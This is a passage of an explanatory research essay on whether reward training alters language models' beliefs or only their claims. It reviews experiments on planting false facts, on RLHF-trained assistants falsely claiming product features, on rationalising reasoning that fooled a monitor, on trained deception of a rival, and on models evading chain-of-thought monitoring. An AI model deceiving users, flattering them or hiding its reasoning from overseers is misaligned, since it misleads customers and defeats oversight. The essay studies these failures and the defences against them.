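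Training for value equivalence differs from training a system to be optimistic. The loss compares the model's estimates of value with the real ones, so it would penalise a model that predicted an average payment of 10 from the investment. It is still a prediction loss, but it covers fewer questions. Such training can leave a system ignorant or mistaken about anything else, but it does not reward a belief for being pleasant. The omissions could matter later if the investor asked how often the investment failed, because the model that predicts 5 every time would imply that it never does.

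Developers can go further and choose a model purely by how well the agent performs with it. Grimm and colleagues mention an algorithm by Joseph and colleagues that takes a similar approach, adjusting the model's parameters instead of the policy's. Under such training, a false model could outperform the true one if its errors compensated for a flaw in the planning, as the robot's pessimism about the bridge compensated for its boldness.

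### Optimism from assuming success

One approach to planning, which treats choosing an action as a problem of inference, produces wishful beliefs even without a faulty policy or a flattering rater. The agent assumes that things went well and infers what it probably did, instead of working out which action would lead to the best result.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains the method, which adds a variable to the agent's model that records whether each step was "optimal". The probability that a step is optimal is e^*r*, where *r* is the reward, which is never above zero. This probability is 1 when the reward is 0 and falls exponentially as the reward decreases. The agent then uses the rules of probability to work out which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal.

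This works well when each action has only one possible result, and the agent favours the actions with the highest reward. Problems arise when results depend on chance. Suppose a risky act has a 0.1 probability of succeeding, with a reward of 0, and a 0.9 probability of failing, with a reward of −10. A safe act always gives −3. The expected reward of the risky act is 0.9 × −10 = −9, so the agent should choose the safe one.

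The probability of an optimal result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × e^(−10), or about 0.100, for the risky act, and e^(−3), or about 0.050, for the safe one. If the agent starts with no preference between them, then given an optimal result it will assign a probability of about two-thirds to having taken the risk, and act accordingly. It will also raise its probability that the risky act succeeded from 10% to 0.1/0.10004, or about 99.96%, given that it took the risk and the result was optimal.

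Levine explains that the method in effect assumes the agent can control what happens to it as well as what it does. The method penalises the agent for departing from the real odds, but the penalty can be small compared with the reward. In this example, raising the chance of success from 10% to 99.96% brings a penalty of about 2.3, while the reward the agent expects rises from −9 to almost 0.

The size of the distortion depends on the stakes. If failure brought −1 instead of −10, the agent's belief in success would rise only to about 23%. The agent can also hold a distorted belief while choosing well. If the risky act succeeded only once in a thousand times, the agent would choose the safe act about 98% of the time, but it would still be about 96% confident that the risky act, if taken, would succeed.

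This is close to believing something because it would be good if it were true. As with Bennett's Credamites, the agent's prior view limits what it can come to believe. If it gives a proposition a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise that probability. But the Credamites could will only beliefs they could sanely have held on the evidence, whereas this agent can become almost certain of something that happens one time in ten.

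Levine's repair holds the dynamics fixed, meaning the probabilities of each result given each action. The agent may change its probabilities of acting in light of the reward, but it has to keep the real probabilities of what follows. The risky act then scores its expected reward, −9, and the safe act scores −3. The agent chooses each act with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, so it takes the risk only about once in 400 times, and it still believes that the risk succeeds one time in ten. It takes the risk at all because the method also favours some variety in its actions. Like a stop-gradient, the repair lets reward affect what the agent does but not what it expects to happen.

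The repair assumes that accurate probabilities are available to hold fixed. But *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which criticises Levine's framework, defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control an unknown system. A real agent has to learn from experience that the risky act succeeds one time in ten, and reward can distort that learning too.

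Suppose developers collect records of a thousand risky attempts, keep the hundred or so that succeeded, and train a model to predict everything in them. The model will learn that the risky act always works. Prediction loss makes it accurate about the records it saw, but the developers selected those records by reward. They could prevent this error by training the model to predict results from all thousand attempts and using the successful ones only to teach it how to act. It would then forecast success about one time in ten, but it might still imitate the risky act.

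## What do experiments show about training and the beliefs of language models?

A model rewarded for calling a kettle safe might come to believe that it is, or might make the claim only for the reward, without disclosing its doubts. The claim would be the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

Reward could change a model's beliefs only if training can give a model false beliefs. There is fairly strong evidence that training can do this, but it comes from a method that uses no reward.

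### Planting false facts

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, planted false claims in models as follows:

1. The researchers describe in detail a world in which the claim is true, such as one where cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.
2. A language model lists the main facts about that world and proposes kinds of document that might mention them.
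3. It writes thousands of these documents, then revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researchers train the target model on the documents with ordinary prediction loss, as if they were more pretraining text.

In the main experiments, researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents to plant false claims. The model then mostly answered questions in line with those claims. In the hardest test, it saw descriptions of both the true and the false version and had to reason about which was more likely. The less plausible a planted claim was, the less often the model chose it. After training on documents which said that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used the cube to solve a physics problem, but it correctly chose the square when it saw both descriptions.

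In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They compared training on synthetic documents with asserting the fact in a persuasive prompt and with editing the parts of the model that seem to store it.

One set of tests checked whether the model used the fact when the prompt didn't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and allow for extra wear on the ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents usually produced this behavior, while direct editing mostly failed.

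Next, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but models that had learned it from documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model. In a separate test of six planted facts in another model, Qwen3-32B, extra time to think also made little difference.

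Slocum and colleagues then fitted a standard probe to ordinary true and false statements. It classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 facts, with the correct labels, and tested it on the one left out. Because the training data included planted falsehoods labeled as false, this probe could have learned a feature that they share.

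The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false news about events after the model's training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. It also missed three of the five false reports about earlier events. It caught technical and scientific falsehoods more easily, but even then it may have detected something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

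Changing one belief can also change unrelated beliefs or fail to change related ones. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model adjusted related beliefs consistently but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter version changed unrelated beliefs less but didn't always adjust the related ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a compromise between prompting and document training, in which a model is trained to treat facts inside a special tag as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but the model abandoned them more easily in conversation than beliefs from ordinary document training.

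What a model already believes limits what it can come to believe, as with Bennett's Credamites. Training can easily make a model believe a false news report, but a new law of gravity is about as hard to instill as the belief that the United States is still a British colony. The training documents work by supplying apparent evidence, much like Byrnes's fifty stories about violent socialists, whereas a reward supplies no evidence.

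### Training for approval

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a reward that conflicted with the truth. They simulated a shop in which an assistant could see information about the products, but the customer, who wanted a particular feature such as 5G support, could see only the prices. Across 3,600 scenarios, they varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information either way.

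They then compared Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's ratings. Here the training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
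| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant multiple-choice questions about the same features to find out whether its beliefs had changed too. They took the probability of the first token in its answer as its internal belief. Training raised the rate of positive claims most where this probability was low. They concluded that the assistant had mainly stopped reporting the truth, and had not become much more confused about it.

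They summarised the gap with a "Bullshit Index", named for the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. The index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the assistant's internal beliefs and its claims. It is near 0 for an honest assistant and for a consistent liar, because the claims of both depend on what they believe. Training raised the index by 0.285.

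The index can also rise when an assistant lowers its standard for making a claim without becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose an assistant's internal beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims the feature for the first two, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims the feature for the third, the correlation falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35, even though it still makes the claim only for the products most likely to have the feature. In the table, the trained assistant still claimed the feature less often when it knew that the product lacked it, which suggests that some of this happened in the experiment.

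Both explanations concern the assistant's statements. If training had also changed its beliefs, its multiple-choice answers should have changed along with its sales talk, so the gap between them is evidence against a change of belief. This evidence has a weakness, because the multiple-choice answers are also outputs of the trained model. The model may have one set of tendencies for selling and another for quizzes, with no more reason to call one its belief than the other.

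Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them, raises the same problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it often gets worse after training on people's preferences. A model that confirms a customer's mistaken calculation may or may not still have the right answer. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) favours the view that it does, citing work by Genadi and colleagues that located sycophancy in particular attention heads, the components that carry information between words. This suggests that training adds flattery as a separate mechanism and leaves the model's knowledge mostly unchanged, though locating sycophancy in certain heads doesn't rule out changes elsewhere.

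### Calibration after training

Calibration is how closely the probabilities assigned to claims match how often those claims turn out true. Before the later stages of GPT-4's training, the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Afterwards, its calibration was much worse. Developers have changed their methods a great deal since, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

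Like the train forecaster that earned a point for each right answer, GPT-4 may have kept an accurate internal estimate of what was likely while its output probabilities became too extreme. A researcher who measured calibration from the output would find overconfidence whether or not the internal estimate had changed, so the result does not show that GPT-4 had lost that estimate.

Liang and colleagues measured belief with the same kind of output probability and found that it shifted less than the assistant's claims. That result is informative, but a large shift would not have shown whether training had changed the assistant's beliefs or only how it answered quizzes.

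### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might show how reward changes beliefs, if it does. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, the model advised people who had to choose between a benefit now and a larger benefit later, and it earned reward for recommending the immediate one. The researchers generated 16 answers to each question, then trained the model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. They repeated this for ten rounds.

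At test time, researchers gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured the opposite choice. As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and increasingly distorted its meaning. In one case, the model was supposed to seek the greatest long-term benefit under these principles, but it recommended the immediate benefit and played down the later one by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

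A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose steadily over training. In 46 of 50 sampled cases, its rating was within one point of a researcher's. The reasoning also misled a small monitoring model in a growing number of cases. In these cases, the monitor detected a violation when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. When Gemini was the monitor, it made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

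The prompt may have encouraged some of the rationalising, because it asked the model for its own view of the right answer before taking it through the principles. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, though in most settings its compliance still declined with training. They ran each experiment only once.

The model behaves much like Byrnes's engineer, who stops looking for flaws in his design at the first excuse. But the engineer ends up convinced, and Howe and Carroll did not measure whether their model was convinced too. They point out that a model could sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning. In four of the five settings, the model could also have learned a preference, such as one for quick or safe rewards, without changing its beliefs about the facts.

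*Why2Speak* (2026) compared stated reasons with probe readings in a model trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to act and when to hold back. The two agreed much more closely after the model had written its reasoning than before. This suggests that the model formed its reasons as it wrote, instead of reporting ones it already had. If so, written reasoning may be a poor guide to what a model believed when it began.

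### Probes before and after reinforcement learning

A more direct approach is to fit a probe before reward training and test whether it still works afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *Honesty Is a Race*. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow, and a program can check either answer.

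The researchers deliberately gave a reward of *b* for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. When the goal doesn't follow, this answer is a bluff, but it still gets *b*. The honest answer gets a reward of *r*, but only if the model's list is correct. If its lists are correct with probability *p*, the average reward for honesty is *pr*, so honesty should survive when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of their models, which had 3 billion parameters, started with *p* at 0.77. If *r* and *b* are both 0.8, this model's average reward is about 0.62 for an honest answer and 0.8 for a bluff.

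The results mostly followed this rule. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven conditions, which also included finding bugs in programs and declining to answer school mathematics problems. The model never ended up bluffing nearly all the time in runs where *pr* was greater than *b*. When *pr* was well below *b*, honesty usually fell sharply.

On puzzles with two-step proofs, the old probe could still use the activations of models whose honesty had collapsed to detect whether the goal followed. So reward had changed the models' answers without erasing this information or moving it to where the old probe could not find it.

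The reward may have helped to preserve it. A valid proof always earned a reward of 1, so as long as *b* was below 1, the model still gained from distinguishing derivable goals from underivable ones. The kettle manufacturer's reward is the same whether or not the kettle is safe, so nothing in it would preserve the model's knowledge of kettles.

Other researchers have found that probes fail after reinforcement learning. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which four models learned from rewards for checkable answers. Results varied widely, but the probes' average score outside their original subject area fell to 0.376, even though the models weren't trained to evade them. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

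A score below 0.5 does not necessarily show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, and Jayabahu built a game to demonstrate this. The prompt told a model whether a secret number was 0 or 1, and the model had to report the number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one version, the model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for doing the opposite. After training, Google's Gemma-2-9B deceived the rival every time.

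A probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, almost perfectly backwards. The model should give allies the true number and rivals the opposite, so a probe fitted only to allies could have learned to read either the true number or the intended answer. If it learned the intended answer, it would be wrong about the truth in every conversation with a rival. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe to both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000, so the true number could still be read from the model.

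The new probe also had about twice as many examples to learn from, which may have helped. A bigger limitation is that the prompt stated the number, so the probe may have detected the number copied from the prompt instead of anything like a belief. When the model had to infer the number, it never learned to deceive reliably. Jayabahu did not repeat Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment. The low scores in that experiment may have the same explanation, or the models may have changed what they represented.

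In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave one model 14 different prompts without changing its parameters. Fitting a new probe for each prompt gave scores from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. A researcher who fitted a new probe after reward training could therefore find a large change even if the model's representation of the truth had hardly changed.

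### What probes and self-reports can miss

The same ambiguity affects probes outside the game. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to statements about capital cities. For these, what is true, what people usually write and what a helpful assistant would say all agree, so the probe may have learned to detect any of the three. They differ for popular misconceptions, where a probe that detects what people usually write would wrongly classify a common error as one of the model's beliefs.

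A probe can also detect what the model is treating as true only temporarily. Slocum and colleagues found that asserting a false claim in the prompt was enough to make a standard probe classify it as true, although the model often gave the claim up when challenged. With that probe alone, they would have credited the model with a belief that a short argument could remove.

Developers train chat models to speak as a particular character, so a model that states a belief may only be predicting that its character would hold it. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* proposes a test for this. A researcher trains the model on documents about what the character believes, then checks whether it states those beliefs only when the prompt gives it that character's name. If so, the model is probably predicting the character.

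Training also shapes how a model answers when asked what it really thinks, so simply asking may not reveal what it believes. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* argues that models' denials of being conscious depend more on reward than on any internal state. Whether or not this is right about consciousness, the kettle manufacturer could just as easily reward its model for adding that it sincerely believes what it says.

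*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* treats measuring belief as the main problem in this research, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. For example, Wang and colleagues planted in a model the claim that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a certain kind of comment, and instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code. The model recognised the claim as false when it considered it directly, but it sometimes wrote such comments when it hid a flaw, as if the claim were true.

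### An experiment that would separate the two answers

In the best evidence so far, reward changes what models say much more than what they represent as true. But that evidence comes mostly from small models and from tasks where the truth was in the prompt or still useful for earning reward. A better test would use beliefs that the model brings with it and a reward that makes the truth useless. It could go as follows:

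1. Choose several hundred facts that the model knows and can use, such as the temperature for baking a cake, and don't state them in any prompt.
2. Assign the facts at random to three groups. In one, reward the model for stating a falsehood. In another, reward it for stating the truth. Leave the third alone.
3. Before training, fit probes to both honest and deceptive conversations, and include popular misconceptions. Use the same probes, unchanged, after training.
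4. Prepare two copies of the original model for comparison. One learns the falsehoods from synthetic documents, and the other receives an instruction to tell them to customers as lies.
5. Give all the models tasks that depend on the facts but look nothing like the rewarded questions, such as programming an oven.
6. Alter the internal state that the probes read, and check whether the models' work on these tasks changes.

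If reward changes only what a model says, the rewarded model should behave like the model that was told to lie. It would tell customers to bake at 450°F but program the oven for 350°F, and the probes would still detect the truth. If reward changes what the model believes, it should behave like the model that learned from documents and program the oven for 450°F.

The result could also be mixed, with the probes still reading 350°F while the model set the oven to 450°F. The last step would then show whether the model still used the state the probes read. If altering that state did not change the oven setting, the model would still have a record of the truth but would not believe it in the full sense, because a belief has to guide what its holder does.

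The length of training also matters, because a short run might change only the model's answers while a longer one also changes its beliefs. Researchers could vary the length of training, with and without continued training on prediction loss. If prediction loss protects beliefs from reward, the rewarded falsehoods should spread more slowly to the oven case when training includes prediction loss.

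## What could be built into AI systems to do the barrier's work?

If Byrnes and Alexander are right, people cannot believe things for a reward because of the way their brains learn. Developers who wanted similar protection for an AI system would have to build it. Researchers have proposed several designs that might provide part of it. They mostly present these designs as ways to make AI systems honest, safe or well calibrated, so the comparisons here with the human barrier are inferences.

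### A world model that reward cannot reach

The design closest to the brain, as Byrnes describes it, is a world model that learns only from prediction loss, with a stop-gradient to keep the policy's reward from changing it. Developers could also train the world model first and then freeze its parameters. Freezing is easy to verify, because anyone with access can compare the parameters before and after the policy's training. But a frozen model can't learn from later data, so if a manufacturer fixes a fault in its kettle, the model will keep predicting the fault unless someone includes news of the fix in its input.

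Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest a similar division within the world model itself:

total loss = loss on the past + loss on the future, with a stop-gradient on beliefs about the past

Suppose a model has inferred from old repair records that a certain valve fails in cold weather, and uses this to forecast next winter's failures. The loss on the past trains its explanation of the records, while the loss on the future trains the forecasts, which rely on the explanation but can't change it. Pressure towards cheerful forecasts would therefore not change the model's belief about the valve. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this division is enough to meet their formal standard.

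A separate world model learns whatever helps it predict, whether or not the policy needs it. In the experiments by Grimm and colleagues, small models did better when training concentrated on what affected value, so separation can reduce performance. Separation also means giving up the usual practice of training one large network for everything. The main reason to expect the design to work is the comparison with the brain, and that comparison is still a hypothesis.

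Even with a perfect stop-gradient, the policy can still choose what the world model sees. Suppose that 10% of a kettle's buyers report a fault, but only 1% of its five-star reviews mention one. A shop's policy is rewarded for sales, and it learns to fetch only five-star reviews because its sales talk is more persuasive when the forecast fault rate is low. The world model will come to forecast a fault rate of 1%, which is wrong by a factor of ten, even though its prediction loss on the reviews it reads will be very low.

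Developers can also let reward influence a system's beliefs by choosing between finished systems, even if reward never changes a parameter in any world model. Suppose they train 20 copies of the world model, and by chance the copies' estimates of the fault rate vary around the true 10%, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. They attach the same policy to every copy and keep the system that sells the most kettles. If the copy with the lowest estimate sells best, the developers will keep an estimate that is wrong in the profitable direction, averaging about 6.3% with 20 copies and about 3.5% with a thousand.

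Bengio and colleagues rule this out for their own design by requiring developers to choose between saved versions of a model only by how well they do on fixed data. A company can follow that rule but can't make its customers do the same. If customers abandon products that give them bad news, their choices will determine which models stay in use.

### A predictor without goals

A more radical option is to leave out the policy. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that training AI agents selects for self-preservation, and that systems trained to imitate people may pick up human faults. Their alternative, the Scientist AI, combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. It estimates probabilities and is meant to have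 no goals of its own.

In the 2026 version, which LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing, the system works as follows:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that every record is either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a report that someone said something.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns from these records to estimate how probable any statement is. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a neutral starting point once the data are taken into account.
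3. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could account for a record, and the Predictor estimates how probable each of them is. When someone has made a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true.
4. Ordinary computer code, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

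The rewriting matters because training on prediction loss alone can teach a model to repeat popular falsehoods. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. If a manufacturer filled the internet with claims that its kettle was safe, an ordinary language model would lower its loss by repeating them. The Predictor would instead learn that the claims had been made and would need to explain them, and an advertising campaign might be a better explanation than the kettle being safe.

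The rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance resembles the human barrier. Developers may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including harmful ones. But its training cannot depend on whether anyone profits from a forecast, so Alston's $500,000,000 could not affect it. This goes further than the human barrier, because the Predictor would have no desires that could influence its beliefs, while people have desires but cannot turn them into beliefs.

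A forecast can still change what it predicts, as when a published warning starts a run on a bank. Fornasiere and colleagues would handle this by asking the Predictor, during training, only what would happen *if* the system published a given number, regardless of the number it would actually publish. Because the question fixes that number, the Predictor gains nothing by choosing one that makes the bank easier to predict. The Scaffold then looks for a number that stays accurate once people hear it, and there may be several. If any figure above 0.5 would produce a run nine times in ten and any lower figure only one time in ten, both 0.9 and 0.1 would be accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the Scaffold must choose between them, using rules that people wrote in advance and can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers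 to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by how far they are from the ideal. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability is then at most *C* × *R*. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any group were dangerous before training, and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

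Multiplying *R* by *C* is easy, but showing that both are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require a Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which a network with random parameters almost never does, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training singles out dangerous Predictors. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it defines safety by what the data imply, so the Predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

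The results so far are theoretical. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way. LawZero's listed research includes an experiment on whether language models detect tampering with their activations, but no test of a trained Predictor. Building one would be expensive because Bengio and colleagues would start from random parameters instead of an existing language model. They think it could use the same kind of network, data and computing power as a language model, but they have not tried this. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, mentions critics who expect the Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter, given how quickly other systems are advancing and how much that costs.

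*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that honest answers can be dangerous too. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that involves building an AI agent to do it. The Scaffold is supposed to withhold such answers, but it relies on the Predictor's estimate of the harm. Another critic, commenting on a forum post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expects any powerful hypothesis generator to form hypotheses about itself. Any mismatch between its model of the world and reality could then work like a lasting goal.

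Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal hidden inside the Predictor would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require many coordinated errors, which training penalises. This reply is stronger against a goal that needs constant deception than against one that needs a few well-placed mistakes. They also accept that the network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

A bigger practical problem is that customers want agents. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that the same honest Predictor can be the core of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The goals would then be in the surrounding code. The Predictor's estimates might stay honest, but an agent that used them could still choose the documents for the next round of training.

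### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers who want to keep using reinforcement learning can change what it pays for. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to reason, give an answer and state its confidence, *q*, that the answer was right. The reward was

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast was.

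Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 1, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.4. Stating 0.5 averages 0.45, and stating 0.7 averages 0.49, the highest possible. A model that states its true chance of success, *p*, earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

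The prediction loss that language models use in pretraining would not work in place of the Brier score. With that penalty, a model whose best answer had an even chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. It could do better by deliberately giving an absurd answer with a confidence close to zero, for a reward of about 0. The same would be true whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier score avoids this problem, as do other suitable scores with a limit on the penalty.

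The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so low confidence was often appropriate. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

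| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the calibration term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the questions the model trained on. On unfamiliar tests, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training, while the combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 without the calibration term.

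An error of 0.21 on new material is still large. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also found uneven results with a reward based on the Brier score alone. A version of the same model had a calibration error of about 16 percentage points on general-knowledge questions like those in its training and about 33 on school mathematics.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to estimate the probability that answers from the correctness-only model were right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, nearly as good as that of the model trained with the combined reward. Running two large models takes a lot of compute, but it lets developers separate confidence judgments from whatever else they reward the first model for.

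Calibration rewards are meant to make accuracy earn the most reward, but they do not reproduce the human barrier, because reward can still shape everything in the model. They work only as long as no other reward interferes. Suppose users also prefer confident answers, and their approval adds *b* × *q* to the reward, where *q* is the model's stated probability of being right. If the real probability is *p*, the model does best by stating *p* + *b*/2. With *b* at 0.2, it will state 0.8 when the real probability is 0.7.

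The method also requires questions whose answers the developers know. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that rewarding true answers differs from rewarding honest ones, since an honest answer is the model's own best guess and may be false. When the developers' answer key is wrong, a model that predicts the key gets more reward than one that says what it believes, and the developers can't tell from the answer or the stated confidence which kind of model they have trained.

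### Keeping reward away from the reasoning

Reward would do a lot of damage in people if it could train the processes that sort beliefs from fantasies. The nearest counterpart in AI development is the set of methods researchers use to find out what a model is thinking, such as reading its written reasoning (its chain of thought) and probing its activations. Developers can protect these methods by showing graders, the programs or models that assign the reward, only the model's answers and actions. Other models can read the reasoning, but what they find must not affect the reward.

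Suppose a sales model writes in its reasoning that an inspection found a fault in the kettle but the shop wants a recommendation, and it then recommends the kettle. If a grader penalises this reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer recommending faulty kettles or by no longer mentioning the inspection. Omitting the inspection may be the smaller change, and it earns more reward from the sales department. After enough of this training, the model would still recommend faulty kettles, but the developers could no longer see that from its reasoning.

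This design preserves a way of noticing when reward has changed a belief, but it does not prevent the change. Developers also give up a convenient way to correct bad reasoning, and they have to pay for the monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes one such drawback, which it calls a "monitorability tax". A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

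The evidence is mixed. In the same work, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. It later turned out that OpenAI had mistakenly given its graders the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

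But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct it to. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning. The model may be harder to monitor simply because it is more capable and has more control over what it writes, so the result doesn't show that reward affected its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders would not prevent a model from gaining that control.

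The design of the network can also make written reasoning less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

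Rewarding a model's answers will change its reasoning to some extent, even with strict rules about graders, because the same parameters produce both. Howe and Carroll found that a model rewarded only for its choices learned to rationalise them.

Developers can also undo the protection themselves by retraining until a model passes the monitor. Suppose reward gives a model a false belief in every training run, and a monitor catches this nine times out of ten. If the developers retrain with a new random start after each alarm, they will need ten attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model will have the false belief too. They will have used the monitor's output to select a model whose false belief the monitor misses, even though they kept that output out of the reward. They should instead respond to an alarm by changing whatever caused the false belief, such as the sales bonus.

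### Limits on what a system can teach itself

People who can't believe something at will can still follow Pascal's advice to act as if they believed it, or read only one side of the argument. A system that writes its own training data, as SEAL does, or keeps notes for later use has similar options. Limiting these options would restrict AI systems more than the barrier restricts people, who are free to arrange their own persuasion.

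Bengio and colleagues strictly limit what the Scientist AI's Predictor can learn from and remember. It trains on a fixed set of records. If developers later observe the effects of its answers, they may add those observations only to the data for a future training run, as ordinary records. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't leave itself a misleading note or pursue a plan that depends on remembering earlier answers.

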